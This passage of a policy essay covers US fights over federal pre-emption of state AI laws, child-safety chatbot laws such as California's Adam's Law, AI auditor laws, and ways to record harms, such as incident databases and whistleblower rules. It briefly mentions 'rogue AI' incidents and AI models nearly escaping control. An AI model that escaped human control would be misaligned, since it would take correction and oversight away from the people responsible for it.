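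President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. It directs officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety and data centres. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered states towards the exempt subjects. If so, it partly explains why chatbot laws have fared better than discrimination laws. Colorado enacted its chatbot law and cut back its discrimination law in the same year.

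The exemption is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it limits only what the officials may propose to Congress. The order also sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and lets the government withhold some broadband money from them, and those sections contain no exception for children. Despite the exemption, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* urges supporters to write to the government in defence of state child-safety laws.

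In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) narrowed it again. The plan would spare states' "generally applicable laws protecting children" and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. Lawyers often use "generally applicable" for laws that don't single out a particular activity, according to Kraus (2026) in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*. On that reading, a ban on abuse images would survive, but Adam's Law, which specifically covers chatbots, might not. The Daily Signal reports that child-safety experts fear the same thing.

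The March plan would also bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. Kraus thinks SB 53's rules on safety plans are a more likely target than its incident reports. He also notes that the plan proposes nothing to protect adults' privacy and mentions safeguards against discrimination only to criticise them.

In June 2026 the White House and senators discussed a package that would pair the Kids Online Safety Act and other protections with pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. Blackburn's office said the package would displace only state laws on the same subjects. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* points out that the Senate's version of the act includes a duty of care, one of the families' main demands, while the House takes a different approach, so a deal would still have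 to settle that question.

Such a trade is probably the most serious way attention to children could hurt other causes. The coalition that beat the moratorium needed child-safety groups, and those groups would have less reason to fight the next one if it spared their own laws.

So far there is little sign of a split. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal law on frontier AI, the Great American AI Act. In a news report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that works on advanced AI, defended the states partly by pointing to their child-safety laws. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight, which campaigned on SB 243, objects that the bill trades away laws on civil rights and consumer protection as well as child safety.

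### Groups and tools that cross over

Some organisations work on both kinds of risk. Encode, which complained about Replika and supported Adam's Law, also co-sponsored SB 53. ArcaMax reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, opposing a ban on state AI laws. The group also wants a duty of care for chatbot companies, but its proposal covers harm to minors, so an organisation with wide interests can still ask for a narrow law.

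Frontier risk has also reached the agenda without bereaved families, through a demonstration of what a model could do. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, attributes a shift in federal attention to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Obernolte and Trahan, legislators worried about advanced AI, wrote a 260-page draft bill. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the draft doesn't mention protecting children because Obernolte wants to deal with that in separate legislation.

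California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that later that month, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI, he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024.

The auditor laws are the best example of a tool that can serve both purposes. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a state registry, due by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do the audits needed to comply with state law. These seem to include the audits under Adam's Law, which begin by 2029 for existing chatbots. Auditors who gain experience with chatbots could later examine hiring software or frontier models. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a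 trade association, objected to a standard that would apply only in California.

SB 53 required incident reports before California had any chatbot law, and Illinois adopted yearly audits of frontier developers two months before Newsom signed Adam's Law, so audits and incident reports did not simply spread from children's laws to other AI laws. Legislators working on children's safety or frontier AI could have borrowed from each other, or from older rules on finance and aviation.

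California's legislature cut a duty of care from Adam's Law, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that U.S. Senate negotiators have put one for AI companies into a draft bill that would also let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft would override state AI laws. Congress has not passed this draft or the House one.

### Standing in for the absent

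An incident database can record harms without waiting for a victim to campaign. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, has collected more than a thousand cases, but it relies heavily on news reports and so tends to miss harms the press doesn't cover. Voluntary reporting to an official body also misses cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of harmful drug reactions and found that reporting systems typically missed 94% of the reactions. A count of chatbot harms based on voluntary reports would probably miss a similar share, and the reported cases wouldn't be typical.

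Reports from insiders work better for accidents that haven't happened yet. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. Employees of AI companies are the people most likely to see a model nearly escape control, so Connecticut's whistleblower law is more useful than its narrow scope suggests.

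Researchers with access to records can find people who don't know they have been harmed, as Obermeyer's team did. Without a legal right of access, which California considered and dropped, they depend on a company's goodwill, as MIT's researchers did in their study with OpenAI. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, but such a right evidently needs a regulator willing to enforce it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

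Citizens' panels choose members by lottery, so they include people who would never write to a legislator. There is some evidence that public input can change an AI system. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and it performed about as well on other tests.

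Panels have had less influence on legislation. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many. Companion chatbots might suit a panel better, because legislators could ask a narrow question, such as when a company should alert a parent, and could make sure the panel included former foster children, adult users and people who had been afraid of their parents.
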